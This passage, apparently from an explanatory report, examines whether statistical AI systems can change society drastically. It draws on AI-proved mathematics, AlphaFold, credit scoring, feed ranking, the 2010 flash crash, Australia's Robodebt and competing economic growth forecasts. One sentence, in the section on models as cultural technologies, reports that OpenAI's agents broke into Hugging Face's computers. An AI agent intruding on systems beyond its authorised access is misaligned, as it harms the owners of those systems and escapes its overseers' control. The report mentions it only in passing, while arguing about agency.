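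The October results give these worries some support. Aaronson wrote the day after their release that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet, and Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without an AI's help. If knowledge requires someone to understand why a thing is true, a proof that only Lean has checked isn't quite knowledge yet.

Other mathematicians are less worried. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, declined to sign and gave his reasons in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind predicts that the objections "will not age well" in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, too long for any one person to absorb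 fully. He thinks groups of mathematicians can learn to interpret AI proofs too, as they have already done for the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Thomas Bloom, who helped explain the unit distance proof, asked himself whether people now understand discrete geometry better and answered with "a moderated yes".

Even someone interested only in how AI will affect society has a good reason to care whether anyone understands the proofs. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know, so nobody can cleanly separate useful answers from the understanding behind them. For example, an engineer who doesn't know that a certain kind of failure is possible won't ask a model to rule it out. But this is an argument for keeping experts involved, and their questions can still lead to very useful answers.

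### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a clearer example of discovery by statistical association. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and measuring that shape can take months or years. AlphaFold learned from shapes that laboratories had already measured. It also compares a protein with related proteins in other species, because two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch when the protein folds.

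Even if current AI were merely statistics, it could still find out things that nobody knew. AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of a huge number of proteins that nobody had measured, and two of its developers shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Yet few people would say that it reasons about proteins. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that AlphaFold is doing "some kind of incredibly complex statistical associations" and that nobody knows what they are, "but they seem to work".

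AlphaFold also shows the weakness of relying on associations. It tends to do worse on proteins with few known relatives, where it has less evidence. A biologist can test an important prediction in the laboratory, but can't test millions of them. Mitchell wants "the right answer for the right reason" because people need to know when they can trust an answer they haven't checked.

### Where checking is slow or impossible

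OpenAI argues that a model that can keep a long argument coherent and connect distant fields will also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. That is plausible, since those skills aren't specific to mathematics. But mathematical results can be checked quickly and almost perfectly, which isn't true of results in most other fields.

Clinical trials test drug candidates reliably but slowly. Nobody can run 5,000 trials to find five good drugs. With five trials and a success rate of one in 1,000, the chance of finding even one is 0.5 per cent. A model would need a much higher success rate, or a cheap test that removes most of the bad candidates first. People face the same difficulty. Roughly nine in ten drug candidates that enter clinical trials fail, yet companies still find new drugs this way. A model that raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten would halve the number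 of trials needed for each new drug, even though most of its candidates would still fail.

The problem is worse in fields where the only check is an expert's opinion. No experiment can settle whether a model's new explanation for the start of a war is right. Historians can compare it with the documents, but several explanations may fit them. Language models are also very good at writing plausible text, so a reader who judges by plausibility will accept many wrong answers. As the table shows, this quickly becomes a serious problem when most proposals are wrong.

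Many jobs include some work that is easy to check and some that is harder to check. A lawyer can look up every case that a model cites and confirm that it exists and supports the point. The lawyer can less easily check in advance whether the argument will persuade a judge, and may get only one chance to find out.

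## Drastic change, and statistical systems that have already altered institutions

The argument's third premise is that changing society drastically takes more than recombining patterns. If this is false, AI could change society drastically even if models never reasoned or discovered anything. We can test the premise on older systems that nobody thinks understand anything, but first we have to decide how much change counts as drastic.

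### Thresholds

The most common threshold for drastic change is based on economic growth. Output that grows at a rate *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth a year | Time to double | Rough example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 231 years | Output per person in Britain in the late eighteenth century |
| 2% | 35 years | A rich economy today |
| 10% | 7.3 years | China for about three decades after 1978 |
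| 20% | 3.8 years | No large economy has sustained this |

Growth of 20 per cent a year would be drastic, but the Industrial Revolution never came close to it. Even in the mid-nineteenth century, output per person in Britain grew by only about 1 per cent a year, a rate that doubles output in 70 years. This growth transformed the country because it continued for generations and because people left farms for towns and factories.

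A second threshold should therefore cover jobs and incomes. Farming employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and about 2 per cent in 2000, a fall of roughly 4 percentage points a decade. An occupation or group of occupations that lost 10 points of all employment in one decade would be shrinking more than twice as fast. Wages and benefits averaged 64 per cent of American business output between 1947 and 2000, and were down to 58 per cent by 2010. Economists argued about that fall, but few people experienced it as a revolution, so a fall of 10 points in a decade seems a fair threshold here too. Other people may prefer other figures, but it matters that they choose them before looking at the results.

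The third threshold is met when an institution stops working as it did before. For example, a court may strike down hundreds of thousands of an agency's decisions, or bank managers may lose authority over a decision they used to make. This can happen while national output hardly changes.

A general-purpose technology spreads through most industries and prompts further inventions, but this can take decades. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. The economic historian Paul David showed that the motors took about two more decades to reach half, partly because owners had to redesign their factories to benefit.

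In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. His definition depends only on the outcome, so a system could qualify without understanding anything. A correction is an abrupt adjustment of prices, employment or institutions after expectations or conditions change. A disappointing technology can cause one too, for instance if investors have paid too much for AI shares.

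### Credit scores

A credit score is a statistical prediction of whether someone will repay a loan, and the formula behind it doesn't explain why people default. FICO, the company behind the best-known American score, uses a person's payment record, debts, length of credit history, recent applications and mix of loans. It keeps its exact formula secret, but lenders' scorecards typically add up points for each characteristic, and a fixed number of points, often 20, doubles the odds of repayment. If the odds are 15 to 1 at a score of 600, they are 120 to 1 at 660, and the expected share of borrowers who default falls from 6.3 to 0.8 per cent.

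Roughly 200 million Americans have a credit score. *The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2013) studies a large car-finance company that adopted automated scoring, and estimates that scoring raised profits by about $1,000 per loan. The company got better at avoiding risky borrowers and at offering larger loans to safe ones. Profits also became more similar across dealerships, which suggests that the score partly replaced local managers' skill.

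In a 2007 report to Congress, the Federal Reserve found that credit scores predicted repayment within every major ethnic group. It thought scoring had probably made credit cheaper and more widely available, although the evidence was limited. Black and Hispanic Americans had much lower scores on average, so a lender could apply one fairly accurate rule to everyone and still turn down some groups far more often.

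People can also give a score more weight than the statistics justify. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, advised caution with credit scores below 620. A borrower with 620 is hardly safer than one with 619. Yet in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) found about twice as many loans with little paperwork just above the line as just below it, and the loans above it defaulted 10 to 25 per cent more often. They concluded that lenders had checked those borrowers less carefully because investors would readily buy the loans. Bubb and Kaufman replied in 2014 that lenders had adopted 620 as a cut-off for closer checks, whether or not they meant to sell the loans. Under both explanations, the guideline changed how carefully lenders examined people's finances.

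### News feeds

A social media company has to choose which posts to show a user first. In 2018 Facebook, which then had over 2 billion users, changed its ranking to favour posts likely to get people interacting. For each post, the software predicts how likely the user is to respond in various ways, such as liking or commenting, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, a like was worth 1 point and a substantial comment 30.

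Suppose a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photograph and a 1 per cent chance of writing a long comment on it. If a like has a weight of 1 and a long comment a weight of 30, the photograph scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.5. An angry post about immigration, with a 5 per cent chance of each response, scores 1.55 and appears higher in the feed, although the user is four times as likely to like the photograph.

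According to the same documents, a Polish political party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led the party to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 per cent. This account is plausible, because a party that wants an audience has good reason to write what the ranking favours, though the team may also have been glad to blame someone else.

The best-known test of whether ranked feeds caused the growing hostility between political camps, as many people claimed, found very little evidence that they did. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, worked with Facebook's parent company, Meta, during the 2020 American election. For three months they gave some users a feed with the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on Facebook and saw more political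 content, but their polarisation and political knowledge did not measurably change. In a related experiment, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues showed users about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources and also found no measurable effect on the users' attitudes.

These were large, careful experiments, and they are strong evidence against the claim that changing someone's feed for a few months will change their politics. They are weaker evidence about ranking in general. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed, so the experiments used an unusually clean feed for comparison. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025) did find an effect on X during the 2024 campaign. Piccardi and colleagues showed some users more posts hostile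 to political opponents, and others fewer, for ten days. Feelings towards the other party shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

None of the experiments could test what happens when ranking changes for a whole country at once. Participants still read posts by parties and newspapers that had already adapted to ranked feeds.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund company set an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-minis to protect its shares against a fall in the market. E-minis are contracts whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies, and these were worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the algorithm aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". This description comes from a report by two American regulators, quoted at length in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

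The rule treated high trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the algorithm sells 900. If fast-trading firms resell those 900 to one another until volume reaches 30,000, the algorithm will sell 2,700 in the next minute, although no new buyer has appeared. Regulators found that the algorithm did place more sell orders as volume rose (CNNMoney, 2010). In one 14-second period, fast-trading firms exchanged over 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200.

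A sale of that size would usually take about five hours, according to Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, but this one took 20 minutes. In the first 13 minutes, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing offers to buy fell to less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. The Dow Jones index fell as low as 9.1 per cent below its opening level. The exchange's software then stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds, and their price began to recover.

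Many individual shares kept falling. In 20 minutes, traders made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their level moments before. Many of these trades were for ordinary savers. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to a penny (Barr, 2010, *SEC administers a flash crash antidote*). By 3.08 p.m., 36 minutes after the sale began, most prices were back to normal.

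The algorithm wasn't the only cause. Markets were already nervous about European debt, and a British trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating E-mini prices, including on that day, with orders he meant to cancel. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, stressed that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume, but they were sold within a few minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the firms that normally stand between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, so they could not absorb the sale.

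They also found that the fastest of these firms traded in much the same way during the crash as on the three days before. Each firm's program could follow its usual rules and still contribute to the collapse.

The crash hardly changed anyone's wealth for long, but it led regulators to rewrite the market's rules. A month later, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, announced that exchanges would halt trading in a share that fell 10 per cent in five minutes. The rule began as a trial for the 500 companies in the index, and regulators later extended it to other shares.

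### Robodebt

The crudest rule, which did the most lasting damage, was part of an automated scheme known as Robodebt. The Australian government used it between 2015 and 2019 to look for people who had been overpaid social security benefits. These benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The scheme took the income employers had reported to the tax office over a longer period, divided it equally among the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared.

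Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly declares no income for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight. If her benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns over A$100, the scheme calculates that she should have received only A$50, which creates a debt of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights. The total is A$5,850, when she owes nothing.

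This mistake was easy to foresee. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, a Conversation article by someone who wrote an expert report on the scheme, points out that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Federal Court judge who approved a first settlement likewise wrote that ministers and senior officials should have seen the problem, since many people on benefits work casually or for part of the year.

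The harm came from how the government used the average. It required people to explain the difference, treated the calculated amount as a debt if they didn't, and then took money from their later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government kept going even though a tribunal had repeatedly rejected income averaging and lawyers had advised that the practice was unlawful. Beach (2026) calls the scheme "a fiasco in public administration" in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The judgment also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

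In 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Albanese quoted those words in his statement on the findings, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission's evidence reopened the court case. Murphy had seen little evidence that officials knew they were breaking the law, but the new claim alleged that they had known or hadn't cared. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion.

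The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) also investigated six people involved in the scheme. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. One intentionally misled another department while officials were preparing the proposal for ministers, and the other misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government.

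### Where the rules got their force

Robodebt's rule was simple division, and it had such large effects because of the authority the government gave it. Similarly, a credit score would have little effect if lenders ignored it, and the fund's algorithm could sell $4.1 billion of contracts only because someone had set it to sell regardless of price. In all three examples, people decided in advance to act on the output, usually without looking at the individual case.

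Automation also let Australian officials apply the rule far more often. According to widely reported figures, they had previously sent about 20,000 notices of this kind a year, and at the height of Robodebt they sent about 20,000 a week. One bad assumption in software can affect everyone it is applied to, whereas caseworkers make different mistakes and some will notice that a claimant has just lost a job.

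Speed mattered most in the flash crash, when people had minutes to notice what was happening. Another automatic rule, the exchange's five-second pause, first interrupted the fall. Speed isn't essential, though. Robodebt ran for over four years, and many people noticed the error in that time but couldn't get the government to stop.

In several of the cases, the rule also changed the data it relied on. The fund's sales increased the trading volume that determined how much it sold next, lenders relaxed their checks just above a score of 620, and a Polish party wrote angrier posts. A rule that predicted well before anyone used it may therefore predict badly afterwards. Robodebt had less of this feedback, since its calculations didn't change what people had earned.

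None of this required intelligence, but accuracy still matters a good deal when a system is meant to bring benefits. The car-finance company made more money because its scores were informative. A lender with bad scores soon loses money on its loans, but a government that collects debts by a bad rule can still get the money, at least until a court intervenes. These cases are better evidence that crude systems can disrupt institutions than that they can improve them.

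The official remedies mostly dealt with how people used the rules. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that departments explain the process in plain language, and that outside experts be able to examine the algorithms. It also asked the government to consider a body to audit such systems. Better arithmetic would have prevented Robodebt, but these measures would also help with a system whose errors are harder to spot.

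Language models can have all four sources of force. One model can serve millions of people, agents can act on its output within seconds, and its text can end up in the training data for later models. A benefits office could already hand its decisions to a model without settling whether the model understands the claims. The model would probably make fewer obvious errors than Robodebt did. But its letters would be more persuasive, and a claimant might find it harder to work out what had gone wrong.

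### Models as cultural and social technologies

Some researchers accept much of the "merely statistics" description and conclude that AI could be very important. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues make the fullest case in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, 2025). The four researchers are a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist. They see a large model as a new way for people to use information that other people have gathered, and compare it with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy. They deny that large models are intelligent agents, or that more data and computing power will turn them into agents.

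Like market prices, election results and government statistics, a language model compresses information and loses some of it. A market price summarises information about what people want and what goods cost to make, and a buyer can act on it without knowing the details. A language model holds an incomplete summary of a huge body of text, so someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly using the work of thousands of earlier applicants.

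Losing information can be dangerous. Farrell and colleagues argue that before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building. Robodebt's fortnightly average fits this account well, because it left out the one thing that mattered, which was when people had earned their money.

Farrell and colleagues think that seeing models as a cultural technology "increases rather than decreases their potential impact", because earlier technologies of this kind were central to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They don't claim to know whether models will matter as much as print or markets did, and they note that the effects of Wikipedia, another new cultural technology, may have been limited. They expect a struggle between the people who produce information and the companies that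 distribute it, and they worry that models may make culture more uniform. They also point out that the institutions societies built to limit the harm from earlier technologies, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks, took long and deliberate effort.

The statistician Shalizi writes in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) that language models have no goals, not even in the sense that a thermostat has one. He compares them to library card catalogues, which also put readers in touch with other people's thoughts.

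This part of the view fits current AI less well. Developers now train models to complete tasks, and agents keep working towards an aim through many steps. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face's computers. Shalizi could answer that an agent is still a model of text with some ordinary software around it. But someone guarding a computer network has to plan for what the whole system will do, and comparing it to a card catalogue gives them little help with that.

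Farrell and colleagues also expected models to be least accurate in situations that were rare or absent in their training data. The experiments with altered riddles support this, but the new mathematical proofs show that models can still find things nobody knew.

These objections don't defeat the main argument, because markets and bureaucracies changed society whether or not models resemble them in every way. Nobody thinks a market wants anything or understands what it trades. If we accept the comparison, we can grant the argument's first premise and still reject its third.

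### Institutional change and growth

A sceptic can reply that all these cases fall short of the other two thresholds. Credit scoring changed lending, but national output did not start growing at 20 per cent a year. Even Robodebt's full cost to the government was only about a tenth of one per cent of Australia's annual output, and much of that was refunds. On this view, an industrial revolution requires abilities that such systems lacked.

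The reply is strong because a single improvement, however useful, raises growth only for a while. If better decisions about loans, hiring and benefits added 10 per cent to output over a decade, growth would rise by about one percentage point a year and then return to its old rate. Ten years of 20 per cent growth would multiply output by 6.2. To grow that much, an economy would have to make far more goods and services and keep finding better ways to make them. Sorting the same applicants more accurately wouldn't be enough. The economy would probably need systems that can do research, design machines and cope with situations their makers didn't foresee.

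In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Farrell and Shalizi argue that the Industrial Revolution required more than steam and electricity. Firms and governments also had to learn to coordinate huge numbers of people, which they did through markets, bureaucracies and statistics. Farrell and Shalizi treat AI as another stage in what they call the Long Industrial Revolution. If they are right, systems without understanding have already contributed to growth on the largest scale.

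However, we can't tell from the history how much bureaucracies and markets contributed on their own, because they developed alongside engines that did physical work and people who invented things. The whole process also took about two centuries. This is good evidence that a social technology can be a necessary part of such a change, but it only weakly supports the idea that one could cause it by itself, let alone within a decade.

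The sceptic can therefore keep the third premise by using "drastic" to mean only growth on that scale. But this makes the conclusion much weaker, because it no longer rules out another Robodebt, a change in who gets a mortgage, or the loss of whole occupations. Normal GDP growth does little to help someone who has just had A$5,850 taken from their benefits.

Even this narrower premise depends on the second premise, that current AI can only recombine patterns and so can't reason or find anything new. Language models can write software and prove theorems, which credit scores could not do. We therefore can't learn much from the older cases about how far such abilities could raise growth. That depends on how much of the economy's work they cover and how quickly firms adopt them.

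## How large the economic effect could be, and how fast

Economists who forecast AI's effect on output usually treat the economy as a list of tasks, such as drafting a contract, answering a customer's question or fitting a pipe. They estimate which tasks AI can help with, how much it saves on each, and what share of the economy's costs those tasks account for. One of the best-known forecasts is a gain of well under 1 per cent over ten years, while in a simulation of automated research, output grows towards infinity within six years.

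### Acemoglu's estimate

The low forecast, from Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), is for total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. He reached this forecast in four steps.

1. About 20 per cent of the work in the American economy, measured by its value, consists of tasks that current AI could help with.
2. For about 23 per cent of that work, using AI would be worth the cost within ten years. That leaves 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 per cent of all work.
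3. On those tasks, AI saves about 27 per cent of labour costs. This is the average from two experiments, one in which people finished writing tasks about 40 per cent faster and one in which call-centre workers resolved 14 per cent more problems an hour.
4. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4 per cent.

TFP gain = 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent

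A rich economy growing at 2 per cent a year adds 0.66 per cent to its output in four months. In the United States, that is still a lot of money, about $200 billion a year.

Acemoglu thinks even this is probably too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Much other work depends on context and has no obvious right answer for a model to learn from, so he lowered the forecast to less than 0.53 per cent. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his estimate in June 2026 was still about 0.55 per cent, with 5 per cent of tasks automated at a profit. He expects GDP to rise more than TFP, by 1 to 1.5 per cent, because better technology also leads firms to invest more.

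### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose markets are competitive and the economy uses its resources efficiently. If one activity becomes slightly more productive, TFP rises by the size of the improvement times that activity's share of the economy:

TFP gain ≈ sum of (share of each activity × saving on it)

If an activity accounts for 2 per cent of costs and becomes 10 per cent cheaper, the saving frees resources worth 0.2 per cent of output. People will also move some labour and equipment in response. But if every input was already where it was worth most, small moves add almost nothing to output, so they can be left out of the calculation.

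The theorem can fail when monopolies, taxes or regulations keep resources in the wrong place, because a technology that shifts those resources may do more good, or more harm, than the formula implies. It can also fail for new products and new kinds of work, which have no existing share to multiply by. Acemoglu thinks the really valuable gains would come from new tasks, but he worries that some of them, such as designing better ways to manipulate people online, would be bad for society.

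The third failure matters most for AI. The theorem is exact only for small changes, because a large change in an activity's cost also changes its share of the economy. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed in 2019 that accounting for this shift almost tripled the estimated damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s. Oil was a small part of the economy until it became scarce, and the shortage then limited production in the rest of the economy.

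For improvements, the correction can go either way. Suppose contract drafting takes 10 per cent of a law firm's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. If clients want the same number of contracts, the firm saves 9 per cent of its time, and its output per hour rises by about 10 per cent. If clients want so many more contracts that drafting still takes a tenth of the firm's time, output per hour rises by 26 per cent (10 to the power of 0.1 is 1.26). So for large improvements, forecasters need to know how much demand will grow for whatever becomes cheaper.

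### Which assumption matters most

Since Acemoglu's estimate is a product, doubling any one input doubles the result. The inputs differ in how far they could plausibly move.

| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| AI can help with twice as much work | 1.3% |
| AI saves 54% of labour costs instead of 27% | 1.3% |
| Using AI is worth the cost on all the work it can help with | 2.9% |
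| All three | 11.5% |

The 23 per cent in the second step could rise a lot and has rather weak support. It comes from a study of where image-recognition software would cost less than a worker looking at the same things. Companies often had to build such software specially for each use, whereas a firm can try a language model on a new task in minutes. Roodman and Bye's figure of a 13-fold fall in prices each year also suggests that a cost calculation from 2024 is already far out of date, although the cost of checking the output has probably fallen much less.

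The 27 per cent saving is harder to judge. Models have improved a great deal since those experiments in 2022 and 2023, but researchers chose tasks where AI seemed likely to help, and the average task may be less suitable. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's framework with different readings of the evidence and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his estimate. Even that gain is far from an economic revolution, but the gap between the estimates shows that the framework's results depend heavily on how the evidence is read.

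### Anthropic's estimate

Anthropic published another estimate in January 2026, based on a million conversations on Claude's website from November 2025 and a million records from its API, which lets other companies' software call the model. Anthropic had Claude estimate how long each task would take a person working alone and how long it took with AI. On the website, tasks whose instructions required a high-school education went 9 times as fast with AI, and those that required a college degree went 12 times as fast.

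Anthropic used Hulten's theorem to estimate from these speeds how much extra growth in labour productivity, or output per hour worked, AI could bring over the next decade. It then discounted the time saved on each task by how often Claude fails at it, and allowed for tasks that AI doesn't speed up. A teacher who plans lessons faster, for example, still spends the same hours in the classroom.

| Percentage points added to growth each year | Website | API |
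|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Allowing for failed tasks and slow tasks | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Even one extra percentage point a year would be important, because it would return American productivity growth to its rates of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

Much of the difference between Acemoglu's and Anthropic's figures comes from their different estimates of how much faster AI makes each task. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) attributes the whole difference to this, but its own table also shows that Acemoglu assumed only about one in four suitable tasks would be worth doing with AI. Anthropic made no such deduction, reasoning that people who already use Claude for a task must find it worthwhile. That choice alone could produce a fourfold difference. Anthropic's figure also includes the effect of extra investment, which Acemoglu's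 TFP figure leaves out.

Anthropic's estimate has weaknesses of its own. An AI system judged how much time it had saved, and people mostly bring Claude tasks they expect it to do well. Anthropic also counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations. It chose that cut-off to reproduce its earlier result of 1.8 points, so the headline figure doesn't independently confirm that result. Including tasks that appeared as few as 15 times would have given about 5 points, so this fairly technical choice changes the figure by more than either correction does.

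### The case for far larger growth

Both estimates are based on how much AI saves on existing work. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this leaves out the most important channel, research. It suggests that even a mild change, such as more fields using deep learning in research, could double the rate of productivity growth.

The economist Charles Jones explains why research matters so much in a talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI and Economic Growth* (2025). Only one person can use a given laptop at a time, but once someone has invented a vaccine, billions of people can benefit from the design. Living standards therefore depend on the total number of ideas, and the supply of ideas depends on how many people are looking for them. New ideas also get harder to find. In the model that Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fitted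 to American data, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to

*R*/*Q*³

where *R* is the resources spent on research and *Q* is the stock of ideas. Each time the stock doubles, the economy needs eight times as much research to keep ideas growing at the same rate. The human population can't keep that up for long. But if AI could do research, companies could copy it, and Jones thinks billions of virtual research assistants are possible.

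Copying AI researchers could then speed up AI research repeatedly, because better algorithms let the same chips run more researchers, who find better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest model of this process. In that model, each doubling of algorithm quality comes sooner than the last if quality has historically grown faster than the research effort behind it, and progress slows down if quality has grown more slowly. The model leaves out that researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, a wait that adding more researchers can't remove.

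*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds links between industries. For example, better software helps people design chips, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth explodes in the model if these feedbacks together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led within six years to a singularity, a point at which the model's output becomes infinite. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the result is best read as a sign that growth would rise until something outside the model stopped it.

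Labour that can be copied could also speed up growth without any new ideas. Today, a country that doubles its machines but not its workers gets less than twice the output. If machines did all the work, including building more machines, that limit would disappear. Suppose every $100,000 of AI systems, robots and power stations produces $50,000 of output a year. If their owners reinvest half of that and 5 per cent of the equipment wears out each year, the stock of equipment and its output both grow by 25 − 5 = 20 per cent a year.

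Trammell and Korinek find that this conclusion holds across many economic models. Fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, though automating research alone might not. But in the example, machines have to do everything, from mining copper to repairing the robots, and a model that can prove theorems meets only part of that condition.

### Bottlenecks

The main objection to these forecasts is that output depends on whatever remains hard to automate. Aghion, Jones and Jones developed the argument in 2019, and Jones and Tonetti have since put numbers to it. They ask what would happen if machines could do some share *s* of the economy's work, measured by cost, in unlimited amounts at no cost. If everything else stays the same, output is multiplied by

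(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the economy can use more of one task to make up for less of another. At σ = 0, it can't do so at all, just as extra engines can't replace a car's missing wheels. At σ = 1, an unlimited amount of even one task would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3.

About two thirds of GDP goes to labour. Suppose half of that, or one third of GDP, pays for cognitive work that could be done remotely on a computer, and AI takes over all of it. Then *s* is one third, 1/(1 − *s*) is 1.5, and the exponent is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Output rises by a factor of 1.5^0.43 = 1.19, so unlimited free cognitive labour would make the economy only 19 per cent bigger.

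| Work that becomes unlimited and free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive labour, 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| All but 5% of work | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The middle column is like a journey in three stages that take equal time. Even if one stage became instantaneous, the trip would still take two thirds as long, so speeding up that stage can raise the average speed by at most half.

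History gives the argument some support. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide what to calculate. The share of American GDP spent on computers rose to 3.1 per cent during the 1990s and has since fallen to about 2 per cent, because prices fell faster than use grew. Average income has stayed close to a trend of 2 per cent annual growth for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and the internet. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) suggests that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to stay on that trend.

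Even on the model's own terms, 19 per cent is probably too low, because it assumes that the output of all other tasks stays fixed, so the people who used to do cognitive work produce nothing. If they all moved into physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of about 48 per cent. Many would do those jobs less well, at least at first, so the real figure might lie somewhere in between. The result also depends heavily on σ, which economists estimate from past data, when no machine could do most cognitive work.

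Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with machines taking over more tasks, including research, as they improve. If machines keep improving relative to people at the rate they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 per cent richer than under the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

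The two scenarios are very different, and the data behind them are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in the past, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". With their figures, machines in American business improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their method can establish only that the gap was at least 0.1 points. The fast scenario also starts with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, about double the starting rate in the other scenario, so it describes an economy that has already changed.

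In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) raises several other problems with the model. New ideas in the model improve machines at every task, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where they could make the most money. The model also has no separate AI workforce that firms could expand by buying chips, and it treats discoveries about AI like any other discovery, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. These criticisms are fair, and the one about incentives is the strongest, but incentives to fix bottlenecks aren't new. Building, teaching and nursing have been expensive for decades, yet people have found it hard to make them much more productive.

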